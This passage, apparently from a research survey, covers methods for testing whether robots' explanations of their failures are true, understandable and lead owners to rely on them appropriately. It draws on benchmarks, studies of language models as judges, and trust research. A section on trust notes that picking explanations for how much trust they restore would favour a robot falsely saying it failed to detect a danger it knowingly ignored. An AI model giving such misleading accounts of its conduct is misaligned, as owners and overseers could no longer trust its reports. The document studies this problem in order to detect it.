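Foutter and colleagues describe the same idea for self-driving cars. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane once the tree is gone. Testers can edit the tree out of the camera image instead of moving a real one, though the edit may change other details that affect what the car does.

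Chance variation is the most common difficulty. Suppose a robot stops in the hall and says it stopped because of the rug, and on the next trip, without the rug, it doesn't stop. If it stops on only half its trips anyway, this is weak evidence for its explanation. The evaluator needs several runs with the rug and several without, in random order. Suppose the robot then stops on all three runs with the rug and on none of the three without. If the rug made no difference, three stops in six runs would all fall on the runs with the rug 1 time in 20. With five runs of each kind, five stops would all fall on the runs with the rug only 1 time in 252.

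A failure can also have several causes, each sufficient by itself. If a robot fails both because it is plugged in and because its joystick controller is enabled, unplugging it won't fix the failure, and the test will seem to refute a reasonable answer. In the strict sense, only the two conditions together are a root cause. The evaluator can test this by removing both, and by adding each one separately to a working robot. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of robot skills, allows for such cases by labeling a failure with up to two root causes.

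Changing only one thing is difficult too. Taking away a rug removes its pattern, raised edge and shadow all at once. The robot might then drive on because the pattern is gone, even though it told its owner that the edge was too high. Testing the robot on a plain mat of the same thickness would distinguish between the two explanations.

Some reruns are unsafe, such as putting a child in front of the robot again to see whether it stops, or having it skip another dose of medicine. In many cases the evaluator can use a dummy or an empty pill box instead. The evaluator can also disconnect the motors and replay the recorded sensor readings through the robot's software with one reading altered. This works only up to the first action that changes, because the later readings depend on what the robot originally did.

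Simulation allows hundreds of reruns without danger, and every run can start from identical conditions. But a simulator contains only the causes its designers included. If sunlight on the floor stops the real robot and the simulator has no sunlight, the evaluator won't discover that cause in simulation. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) notes that differences between simulation and reality limit the usefulness of simulated failures. Simulation may still be good enough for comparing programs. Navasardyan and colleagues found that their 13 models ranked almost identically on real and simulated recordings, with a correlation of 0.95, although those models judged success rather than explaining behavior. A sensible compromise is to run most tests in simulation and repeat a random sample on the real robot.

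Software engineers have an easier version of this test, because they can rerun a program in seconds. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had language models explain why a program had failed and then repair it. They then reran the test that had exposed the fault. With one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a particular way of selecting the evidence, 89 per cent of repairs passed when the explanation was in the highest-scoring quarter, and 34 per cent when it was in the lowest. With no explanation, 50 per cent passed. A bad explanation may therefore be worse than none, though some of the gap could arise because some faults are easier both to explain and to repair. A successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation is true, since a different change might also have made the test pass.

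### How many incidents are enough

In an invented example, a robot gives no false answers about 60 independent incidents. If its true rate of false answers is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent, so the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of incidents gives a quick approximation of this limit. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 299 independent incidents without a false answer.

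If 4 of the 60 answers are false, the observed rate is 6.7 per cent, and Wilson's method gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 16 per cent. An owner who asks one question a day could therefore get a false answer as rarely as about once a month or as often as more than once a week.

It is tempting to get 60 answers by staging 20 incidents and asking about each in three ways. But all three answers depend on the same record, and if the charger is missing from it, all three will probably be false. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the answers about one incident are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With three answers per incident, the effective number is:

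effective number = answers ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

| Correlation between answers | Effective number of incidents | Upper limit if no answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

If no answer is false, the results give no information about ρ, so the cautious assumption is that ρ is 1. The simplest solution is to count incidents instead of answers and treat an incident as failed if any of its three answers is false. The different phrasings still help because they can expose errors that a single question would miss.

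Comparing two programs takes more incidents than people tend to expect. Suppose both explain the same 60 incidents. In 6 of them only program A gives a false answer, in 2 only program B does, and in the other 52 they do equally well. Only the 8 incidents where they differ help show which program is better, and if the programs were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would still happen about 29 per cent of the time. Navasardyan and colleagues similarly object that researchers typically compare robot control programs on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to tell them apart with confidence.

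### Scoring "I don't know"

A program can lower its rate of false answers by declining to answer difficult questions. The table gives invented results for three programs that explain the same 60 incidents. The record contains the cause of every incident.

| | Answers everything | Abstains when unsure | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 48 | 28 | 0 |
| False answers | 12 | 2 | 0 |
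| Abstentions | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Share of given answers that are false | 20% | 7% | No answers given |
| Score if a false answer costs 1 point | 36 | 26 | 0 |
| Score if a false answer costs 3 points | 12 | 22 | 0 |

A developer could truthfully advertise the cautious program as 93 per cent accurate, even though it explained fewer than half of the incidents. Evaluators should always report the numbers of true answers, false answers and abstentions together.

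The last two rows give one point for each true answer and none for an abstention. Which program scores higher depends on the penalty for a false answer. A larger penalty makes sense when a false answer would do more harm, as with medicine compared to coffee. If the penalty is 3 points, a program that has probability p of being right gains on average by answering only when p − 3(1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above 75 per cent.

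Sometimes the robot is right to say it doesn't know. To test for this, the evaluator can delete every trace of the cause from a few records. If the charger was the cause and the robot still blames it, the robot is guessing, and the answer should count against it even though it is true. HEXAR replied once that it lacked the information, and its scoring counted that reply as inaccurate, just as it would have counted an invented obstacle, although a separate measure recorded false statements.

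### Language models as judges

Scoring hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so many researchers give the job to a language model, with some encouraging evidence. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average agreement (kappa) of 0.80 between people who rated the same 1,994 items, and several models did about as well, including GPT-4.5 at 0.81. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used two judges and kept the lower score. Those scores agreed with people's at kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 for final results, but only 0.48 for whether a plan to check an explanation was sound.

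Other results are much worse. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and people, measured by kappa, was 0.40 on whether the answers rested on the source text and only 0.14 on whether they were correct. GPT-5.4 gave higher marks for correctness than people did.

High agreement can also mislead. Porbeck and colleagues had 12 people rate 24 explanations of software faults. On average, three models agreed with individual human ratings 86 per cent of the time on whether an explanation identified the problem, and 74 per cent on whether its causal chain was clear. The researchers conclude that the models are reliable on these points. But the people had judged that 91 per cent of the explanations identified the problem and 78 per cent had a clear causal chain, so a judge that approved every explanation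 would have agreed with them more often than the models did. The test contained too few bad explanations to show whether the models could recognise one.

Anyone or anything that judges a robot's explanations must be able to recognise a false one that sounds right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images. They rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers presented alone, but only 30 per cent when a plausible explanation came with them. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points because the models also accepted more of the right answers, so accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter instead, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

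Cai and colleagues did not give their judges the correct answer. In a staged test, the evaluator knows the true cause and can tell the judge, which should make the judge harder to mislead.

How much the judge has to assess at once also matters. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) planted one illogical step in each of 450 mathematical solutions. When three models had to assess only that step, they rejected it in 83 to 95 per cent of cases. When they had to find it in the whole solution, they picked the right step in 56 to 68 per cent of cases, and also reported errors in 40 to 55 per cent of the sound solutions. These were older models, but the gap is a good reason to have a judge check one claim at a time.

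A judge that is unreliable on single answers may still be useful for comparing systems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human and machine ratings of single responses correlated at only 0.14 to 0.60, but agreed substantially better when averaged for each model.

An evaluator who uses a judge should first test it on answers that people have already scored, including many false ones. The evaluator can then use the judge's error rates to correct its estimate of how often the robot's answers are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge catches 70 per cent of false answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. If it flags 10 per cent of a robot's answers, the estimated rate of false answers is (10 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5), or 7.7 per cent. People should still check every answer that matters for safety.

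### Public benchmarks

No established benchmark measures whether a robot answers its owner truthfully. In the closest tests, a model watches a recording and describes what went wrong. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, tested their own model, ARMOR, on four sets of recordings. Another language model scored how closely each explanation matched a reference explanation in meaning. The table includes Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, which received three examples.

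| Recordings | Origin of the failures | ARMOR, success or failure judged correctly | ARMOR, explanation match | Claude 3.7, explanation match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench | Induced in simulation | 91.7% | 0.718 | 0.473 |
| ManiSkill | Induced in simulation | 99.0% | 0.673 | 0.398 |
| Sparrow | Real warehouse work | 73.3% | 0.503 | 0.407 |
| ARMBench | Real warehouse work | 72.5% | 0.698 | 0.685 |

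A match of 0.7 is a similarity score from a machine judge, with the weaknesses described above. It doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the explanations are true. Newer models may well do better than Claude 3.7.

FailBench is broader, with 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, but it tests only whether a model can tell success from failure. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, where 0.50 is chance. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully in place. A narrator that works from video will have trouble explaining a failure it can't detect. *LabRobFail* (2026) goes further, with questions about when a chemistry lab robot failed, what type of failure it was and how to correct it. ViFailback-Bench, from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, has questions about what went wrong and why in real recordings.

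All of these test an observer's account of a recording. None of them appears to test a robot that can consult its own log. They also don't seem to include questions with false assumptions or give credit for a justified "I don't know".

### Real homes and lucky guesses

Testers can stage only the faults they have thought of. In a home, a worn wheel, a relative's visit and a software update may combine to cause a failure, and nobody will have written down the cause in advance.

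FailBench gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Eight of its sets contain failures that happened naturally, and five contain failures that people acted out, scripted or created from existing recordings. One of those five has no successful attempts and therefore no comparable score. A simple average of the published scores gives Gemini 3 Flash 0.74 on the eight natural sets and about 0.8 on the other four. The gap is slightly larger for the second-best model, Gemma 4. The sets also differ in robots and tasks, so the origin of the failures may not explain the gap. The lower scores on natural failures are still worrying, and the drop could be larger for explanations than for yes-or-no verdicts. An evaluator can reduce the problem by collecting real incidents from volunteers' homes and having engineers investigate them, although the engineers will sometimes be wrong too.

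A correct answer may also be a guess. If half of the staged faults involve the charger, a program that always blames the charger will be right half the time. Running the same test without the log shows how well the program can score by guessing, and only an improvement on that score is evidence that it uses the log. Including pairs of causes that look alike, such as the charger and the joystick controller, makes guessing harder. A program that chose at random between the two would get all ten cases in a test right about 1 time in 1,000. But it would get any single case right half the time, and an owner who is told that the robot is charging can't tell from that answer whether the program guessed or read the log.

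## Testing whether untrained people understand it

A true answer can still fail if the owner misunderstands it. Suppose the coffee robot tells two people "I can't drive while I'm plugged in". One unplugs it, but the other thinks it has to finish charging and leaves it alone until the evening. If both say the answer was clear, asking them "Was that clear?" does not reveal the misunderstanding.

### Why people overrate their understanding

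The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

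People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts and film plots, and almost absent for procedures such as cooking pasta.

One reason may be that "understanding a device" can mean knowing how to operate it or knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse the two. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone, not to learn about radio waves. Similarly, a robot's owner who claims to understand it well may mean that they know how to ask it for coffee.

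*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) tested this idea on 83 students, who rated their understanding of 15 devices and then explained two, a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. At the start, some students rated their general understanding, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. Students asked the more specific question overrated their understanding by about 0.6 standard deviations less. According to the paper, this overrating disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. The combined analysis seems to treat each student's two ratings as if they came from different people, but the reduction also appears for each device separately.

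Some of the illusion comes from asking a vague question, so a designer who wants a rating should ask "How well do you understand what kept the robot on its charger?" instead of "Was that clear?"

Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* discusses another possible cause, regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high rating by mistake tend to give a more ordinary one next time, whatever happens in between. This could account for part of the drop, but it doesn't obviously explain why ratings for procedures stayed about the same.

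Wilson also describes research in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher when told that scientists understood them. A robot that states its reason confidently might likewise lead its owner to mistake the robot's information for their own understanding. Nobody seems to have tested this with robots.

Most of these experiments measured what people already knew. A robot's owner has just heard an explanation, but that may not stop them from overestimating how much they understand. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to this when someone explains things to them. They assume that because they can follow what they observe, they also understand the mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

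An owner doesn't need a deep explanation, though. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's understanding as coarse and full of gaps, but points out that scientists' understanding may not be so different and that science still works. The coffee robot's owner can know nothing about motor controllers and still understand the answer well enough if they know that the plug matters and the battery level doesn't. A comprehension test should check whether they know this.

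### What each measure can detect

The table compares five measures, applied to the coffee robot.

| Measure | What the tester asks | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How clear was the answer, from 1 to 7?" | Jargon, rambling, answers people dislike | Confident misunderstanding |
| Retelling | "In your own words, why did the robot stay put?" | Missing or invented steps in the listener's account | Repetition without understanding, and understanding that a person can't put into words |
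| Predicting the next action | "If you ask for coffee again now, what will it do?" | Whether the listener can apply the answer | Correct predictions based on a wrong cause |
| Predicting a changed case | "What would it have done with the same battery level but no plug?" | Which condition the listener believes made the difference | Beliefs about conditions that the question leaves unchanged |
| Fixing the problem | "Please get the robot to bring the coffee." | Whether the listener can act on the answer | Lucky attempts, and the right fix for the wrong reason |

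Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. On the scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, for example, people rate whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough. An answer that scores low probably needs rewriting, but a high score is weaker evidence that people understand the answer, because they often think they understand things better than they do (the illusion of explanatory depth).

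Ratings also depend on things other than understanding. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a harder version of noughts and crosses. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. People found the explaining robots livelier and more humanlike, but not more competent or intelligent. They also rated two robots that gave no explanations differently for likeability, perhaps because the robots had different colours, voices and seats at the table.

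The participants also bet on the winner of each game, but this didn't test whether they could predict the robots' behavior, because both robots used the same game-playing program and neither was more likely to win. To test understanding, the researchers could have asked where the explaining robot would move next. Even then, listeners might have learned little about the program, because a separate set of 12 hand-written rules produced the justification after the program had chosen each move.

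Asking people to retell the robot's answer can show what they missed or misunderstood. Before the test, the tester lists the points a good retelling needs: the robot was plugged in, a rule stops it driving while it is plugged in, and unplugging it would let it go. "It was charging" includes only the first point. "It was charging, so it has to fill up first" adds a false claim that wouldn't show up in a clarity rating. A short unrelated task between the answer and the retelling makes it harder for people to repeat the robot's sentence from memory.

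Any clarity rating should come after the retelling, because trying to explain something shows people what they don't know. But in Wilson's two experiments, ratings also dropped for devices people hadn't explained, and part of the drop lasted a week. Clarity scores from a household tested every week could therefore fall even if the robot's answers are no worse.

### Finding the fault and choosing the fix

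*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), one of the more informative robot studies, tested whether people could use the explanations they were given. The researchers recruited 80 people online and kept 70. Participants watched a simulated Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm, move things like a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They saw three successful runs, then six failures without explanation, then 12 failures with the type of explanation assigned to their group. After each failure, they had to name the cause and suggest a solution.

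One of the five groups received no explanation. The second heard only which action had failed, such as "Robot could not find the object." The third also heard the circumstances, such as that the object was hidden from view. The fourth heard the failed action and the last step the robot had completed, and the fifth heard all three pieces of information. The researchers measured how much each person improved over their own results on the six unexplained failures.

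People who heard the circumstances got better at naming the cause than those who heard no explanation (p = 0.0012) or heard only about the robot's actions (p = 0.014). They also got better at finding the solution than those who heard no explanation (p = 0.007). Explanations that included the last completed step worked better than no explanation, but the reported results don't show that mentioning this step adds any benefit once people know the circumstances.

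The study also separated faults that people could see, such as an object out of reach, from faults inside the robot's hardware or software. The fullest explanations helped people name both kinds of cause, but significantly improved their choice of solution only for internal faults, perhaps because people could already tell from the pictures what to do about the visible ones. The coffee case falls in between, since the owner can see the plug but not the rule.

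Naming the cause was the easier test because the fuller explanations practically stated it. A person who has just read that an object is hidden from view can answer "it was hidden" without understanding much. Finding the solution takes one more step, and the explanations helped with that less consistently. In the follow-up study, machine-written explanations also clearly helped people name the cause (p = 0.0005), but the evidence that they helped people find the solution was weaker.

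The follow-up also shows why designers should check that explanations are true before testing whether people understand them. In the new setting, an office, ten versions of the program that wrote the explanations produced exactly the right text about 82 per cent of the time on average. The researchers used the best version, but some participants may still have received a wrong explanation. Anyone who understood a wrong explanation would have named the wrong cause, and the test would have counted that as a failure to understand.

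Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) found in *Improving robot transparency* that a live display of a robot's decision-making substantially improved naive observers' understanding of the robot. The benefit may not carry over to a single sentence spoken afterwards when someone asks, because that answer covers one event, while a display lets people connect many decisions with what the robot does.

### Choosing between two clear explanations

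In an invented example, a designer tests two explanations of why the coffee robot stayed put, each on 100 people. Both average 6 out of 7 for clarity, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either. The designer then describes a new situation and asks each listener whether the robot will go to the kitchen or stay where it is. Of those who heard the first explanation, 58 per cent predict correctly, compared with 81 per cent of those who heard the second.

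Interpreting this result also requires knowing how well people do without any explanation. If they are right 50 per cent of the time, the first explanation would remove 8 of every 50 errors (16 per cent), and the second would remove 31 (62 per cent). The first would then help only a little, even though people find it clear.

The other is the margin of error. With 100 people per explanation, the 95 per cent interval for the 23-point difference runs from about 11 to 35 points, so the second explanation almost certainly produces better predictions. With only 26 people per explanation, nearly the same percentages (15 correct predictions against 21) would give an interval from about −1 to 47 points, and the designer couldn't rule out that the explanations were equally good. The groups in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* were even smaller, although each person judged many failures.

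If both explanations are true, the designer should choose the second. But suppose the first is "A safety rule stopped me", which is true but doesn't tell listeners when the rule applies, and the second is "My battery was too low", which is false. The second could still score 81 per cent if most of the test situations resembled everyday life, where a robot's battery is usually low when it's on the charger and full when it's off.

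| Situation described | Listeners asked | What the robot does | What a listener who blames the battery predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugged in, battery low | 45 | Stays | Stays |
| Unplugged, battery full | 36 | Goes | Goes |
| Plugged in, battery full | 10 | Stays | Goes |
| Unplugged, battery low but usable | 9 | Goes | Stays |

If all 100 listeners blame the battery, the 81 in the first two rows will predict correctly and the 19 in the last two will be wrong. With 25 listeners in each row, listeners with the same false belief would score 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Listeners who knew about the plug would score 100 per cent on either version.

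To catch a false belief like this one, the tester needs situations where the likely explanations lead to different predictions. The designer first has to think of the mistakes people might make, and the retellings are a good place to find them. If several people mention the battery, the next test should include a full battery with the plug in.

In this example, the designer should use neither explanation. The second is false, so its score doesn't matter. The first leaves out a condition, so the designer should add it, as in "A safety rule stops me driving while I'm plugged in", and test the new wording on people who haven't heard either of the old ones.

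### Who counts as untrained

Researchers identify non-experts in different ways. Das, Banerjee and Chernova define them as people without formal training in robotics, artificial intelligence or machine learning, but they screened participants by score. They removed the 10 people who got everything right before hearing any explanations, assuming these people weren't novices. This screening could exclude an observant person who had never seen a robot and keep an engineer who made one mistake.

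Cruz and colleagues compared explanations based on probabilities with more technical ones, and asked participants to rate their own machine-learning expertise from 0 to 10. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but people are not very good at judging what they know. The researchers recruited "master" workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These workers had done well on a wide range of online tasks, and may follow written instructions more carefully than most robot owners would.

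In the board-game study by Ambsdorf and colleagues, 48 of the 92 participants had a profession related to computer science. More than half were students, and only 11 were over 40. The study is reasonable evidence of how that group sees robots, but not of how retired people would understand one.

Like adults, children live with robots and misjudge what they know. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children in each of three school years. Those in second and fourth grade, typically aged about 7 to 10, overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. A child who says "I get it" should therefore have the same chance as an adult to show what they would do next.

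Researchers would do better to ask participants directly about their education, work and experience with robots, and to report results separately for people who differ in these. Untrained people may still be experienced. An owner who has lived with a robot for six months may have had no instruction, but will know many of its habits and have some wrong beliefs about it. An explanation that works for a newcomer may not be enough to correct a belief that an owner has held for months.

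### What online studies leave out

Online studies are popular because they reach more people and show everyone the same events. Ambsdorf and colleagues cite earlier research in which video studies of people and robots generally gave results comparable to live ones. They also cite evidence that people can feel more empathy for a robot, and be more willing to cooperate with it, when it is physically present. The generally comparable results don't settle whether people understand an explanation equally well on video and in person.

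The online tests also made the task easier than it would be at home. Participants in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* knew that something had gone wrong, saw the final scene from three angles, and received a score for their answer after each failure. The group without explanations got the same help, so the comparison between groups is fair, but an owner coming in from another room would probably do worse than any of them. The researchers also limited the test to faults they expected users to understand.

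Cruz and colleagues acknowledge another problem with asking people how useful an explanation is when they don't have to do the task. They kept the survey short because a longer one would have cost more and tired people.

Good evidence from repeated sessions in real homes appears to be scarce. For example, Gebellí and colleagues' system, which shortens explanations over time, has been tested in simulated conversations but not with users. Repeated sessions matter because an owner may understand an answer when they hear it but remember only "something about charging" a week later.

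A small home study could test this without much equipment. After the household agrees to occasional staged faults, a researcher plugs in the robot while its battery is low. The owner asks for coffee, hears the robot's explanation and tries to fix the problem. A week later, the researcher plugs the robot in again with a full battery. An owner who remembers that being plugged in stops the robot from moving will unplug it, but one who blamed the low battery won't know why it isn't moving.

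## Testing whether people rely on the robot when they should

Suppose a home robot doesn't bring a man his evening tablets and, when he asks why, tells him he has already taken them. He can believe it or look in the pill box. Looking wastes a minute if the robot is right, but saves him from missing a dose if it is wrong. A good explanation would lead him to accept the robot's account when it is right and to check when it is wrong. An explanation can be true and easy to understand without having this effect, so researchers have to test for it separately.

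### Trust in the robot, trust in the explanation, and reliance

Researchers use "trust" for more than one thing. Trust in the robot is an attitude about how well it will do its job, while trust in an explanation is the belief that a particular answer is correct. Reliance is what the person does, such as going to bed without looking in the box.

Trusting a robot, believing its explanations and relying on it don't always go together. An owner may trust the robot to fetch coffee but not believe its explanations. Another may believe the robot when it says "my camera is dirty", and trust it less as a result. Someone who can't get out of bed may rely on the robot whether or not they trust it.

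Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, apply ideas from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They adopt a definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their view, an explanation should make people's trust match what the robot can do, rather than simply increase it, because people overuse a system they trust too much and stop using one they trust too little. They recommend combining a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people's decisions match the robot's.

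Sanneman and Shah also argue that people need to know which tasks a robot does well. For example, a semi-autonomous vehicle may drive well on highways but worse in cities because it has had less training there. Similarly, a home robot might be good at carrying cups and bad at recognising tablets. They also note that performing a task and explaining it are different skills. A robot may recognise objects accurately but explain its mistakes badly. It may also explain well but perform badly, so an owner who hears good explanations about coffee shouldn't conclude that the robot is good with medicine.

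### Why a rise in trust is not a success in itself

An honest explanation of a fault should often lower trust. If the robot says it can't tell two white tablets apart, an owner who still trusts it with medicine hasn't understood the explanation. A designer whose goal is higher trust would have a reason to remove the robot's admission.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) shows how this could reward dishonesty. Participants worked with a robot or a virtual human that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Blaming a detection error repaired people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting to the choice repaired only their view of its ability. A manufacturer that selected explanations by how much trust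 they restore would therefore tend to pick "I didn't detect it", even when the robot had detected the danger and gone ahead.

Trust ratings also depend on the rater's own results. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The robot's correct and incorrect advice followed a fixed script, so people with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different decisions.

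People who made more correct decisions still rated the robot more favourably. In the first experiment, people who made 10 percentage points more correct decisions rated the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis accounted for the type of robot and how often people followed its advice. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an owner's rating of the robot after a good week may partly reflect the owner's own good decisions.

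### Counting good and bad reliance

In an invented example, a robot makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. Three similar groups of people receive the same recommendations with different explanations. A decision counts as correct if the person follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| Invented results | No explanation | Persuasive but false explanation | Faithful explanation |
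|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 70 | 78 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 14 | 19 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| All recommendations followed, out of 100 | 84 | 97 | 82 |

The false explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 76 to 79, so it would look like an improvement in a study that reported only this total. But people catch only 1 of the robot's 20 errors, down from 6. They would have made 80 correct decisions by following every recommendation. Only the faithful explanation raises the total above 80.

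Measuring how often people follow the robot would be even more misleading, because the false explanation scores highest (97) and the faithful one lowest (82). A measure of behaviour therefore needs to separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so the evaluator has to know which recommendations are right.

The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. With no explanation, people follow 14 wrong recommendations and reject 10 right ones. With the false explanation, they follow 19 wrong ones and reject 2 right ones. If following a wrong recommendation does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the false explanation is worse than no explanation. That seems likely for medicine, where rejecting good advice may only mean checking the pill box unnecessarily.

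The harm also grows if the robot becomes less reliable. Suppose a faulty update leaves it right only half the time, and people keep following its right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before. Out of 100 decisions, they would get about 59 right with no explanation, 51 with the false one and 83 with the faithful one. The false explanation, which seemed to help when the robot worked well, would now lead to worse decisions than no explanation.

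A person who agrees with the robot might have made the same decision without it. To see whether the robot influenced a decision, evaluators can ask people to decide first, then show them the robot's recommendation and let them change their minds. However, people who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it than they would be at home.

Errors also need to be frequent enough to study. At one decision a day, a household with this robot would take about 100 days to see 20 wrong recommendations. Evaluators can stage more errors to save time, but people who see a robot fail often will probably trust it less, so the results may not apply to a robot that rarely fails.

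### Reasons that contain no information

People may respond to an explanation merely because it offers a reason, whatever that reason is. The best-known evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The request counted as a small favour if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as a large one if the experimenter had more.

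| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to a familiar form of request without thinking about its content, but pay more attention when agreeing would take effort.

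Later studies cast doubt on this. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Folkes repeated the photocopier experiment with some changes. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies also failed to reproduce the 1978 result. Langer and her colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

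The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the original figures in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The groups asked for a small favour had only 15 or 16 people each. Across small and large favours combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 50 per cent when given the empty reason and 62.5 per cent when given the real one. The empty reason therefore added 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. Gelman argues that the data are too noisy to support the original conclusion, though he doesn't claim that it is wrong.

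In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with software. They asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got explanations with details of the calculation, and ten got empty explanations, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

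Only 2 of the 10 people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of 10 given empty explanations and all 10 given real ones. Six people given real explanations strongly agreed, compared with three given empty ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

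This suggests that empty reasons can affect behaviour as well as ratings, but the evidence is weak. A split of four to none between two groups of ten would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. All the participants had a background in information technology, so they were not typical untrained users. There was no correct lunch, so choosing salad can't show whether people relied on the app too much.

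The supposedly empty explanation also claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim and not to the mere presence of a reason.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found a different reaction to "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but not faithful. Participants judged, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. They leaned towards their own intuition, and bogus explanations did not simply make them follow the AI. This result may not carry over to robots, because people have opinions about songs, but a robot's owner may have no independent idea why it skipped a room.

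Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies should compare real explanations both with empty ones and with no explanation. This comparison would be useful for robots too. If an empty explanation such as "I stayed here because I wasn't able to go" raises trust as much as the answer about the charger, the rise has little to do with the information in the answer.

### When accuracy matters more than explanation

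How often the robot is right may influence trust more than anything it says. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared the effects of accuracy and explanations using software that labelled tweets as offensive or not. The analysis covered 286 people, who each labelled 15 tweets alone and then labelled them again while seeing the software's answers.

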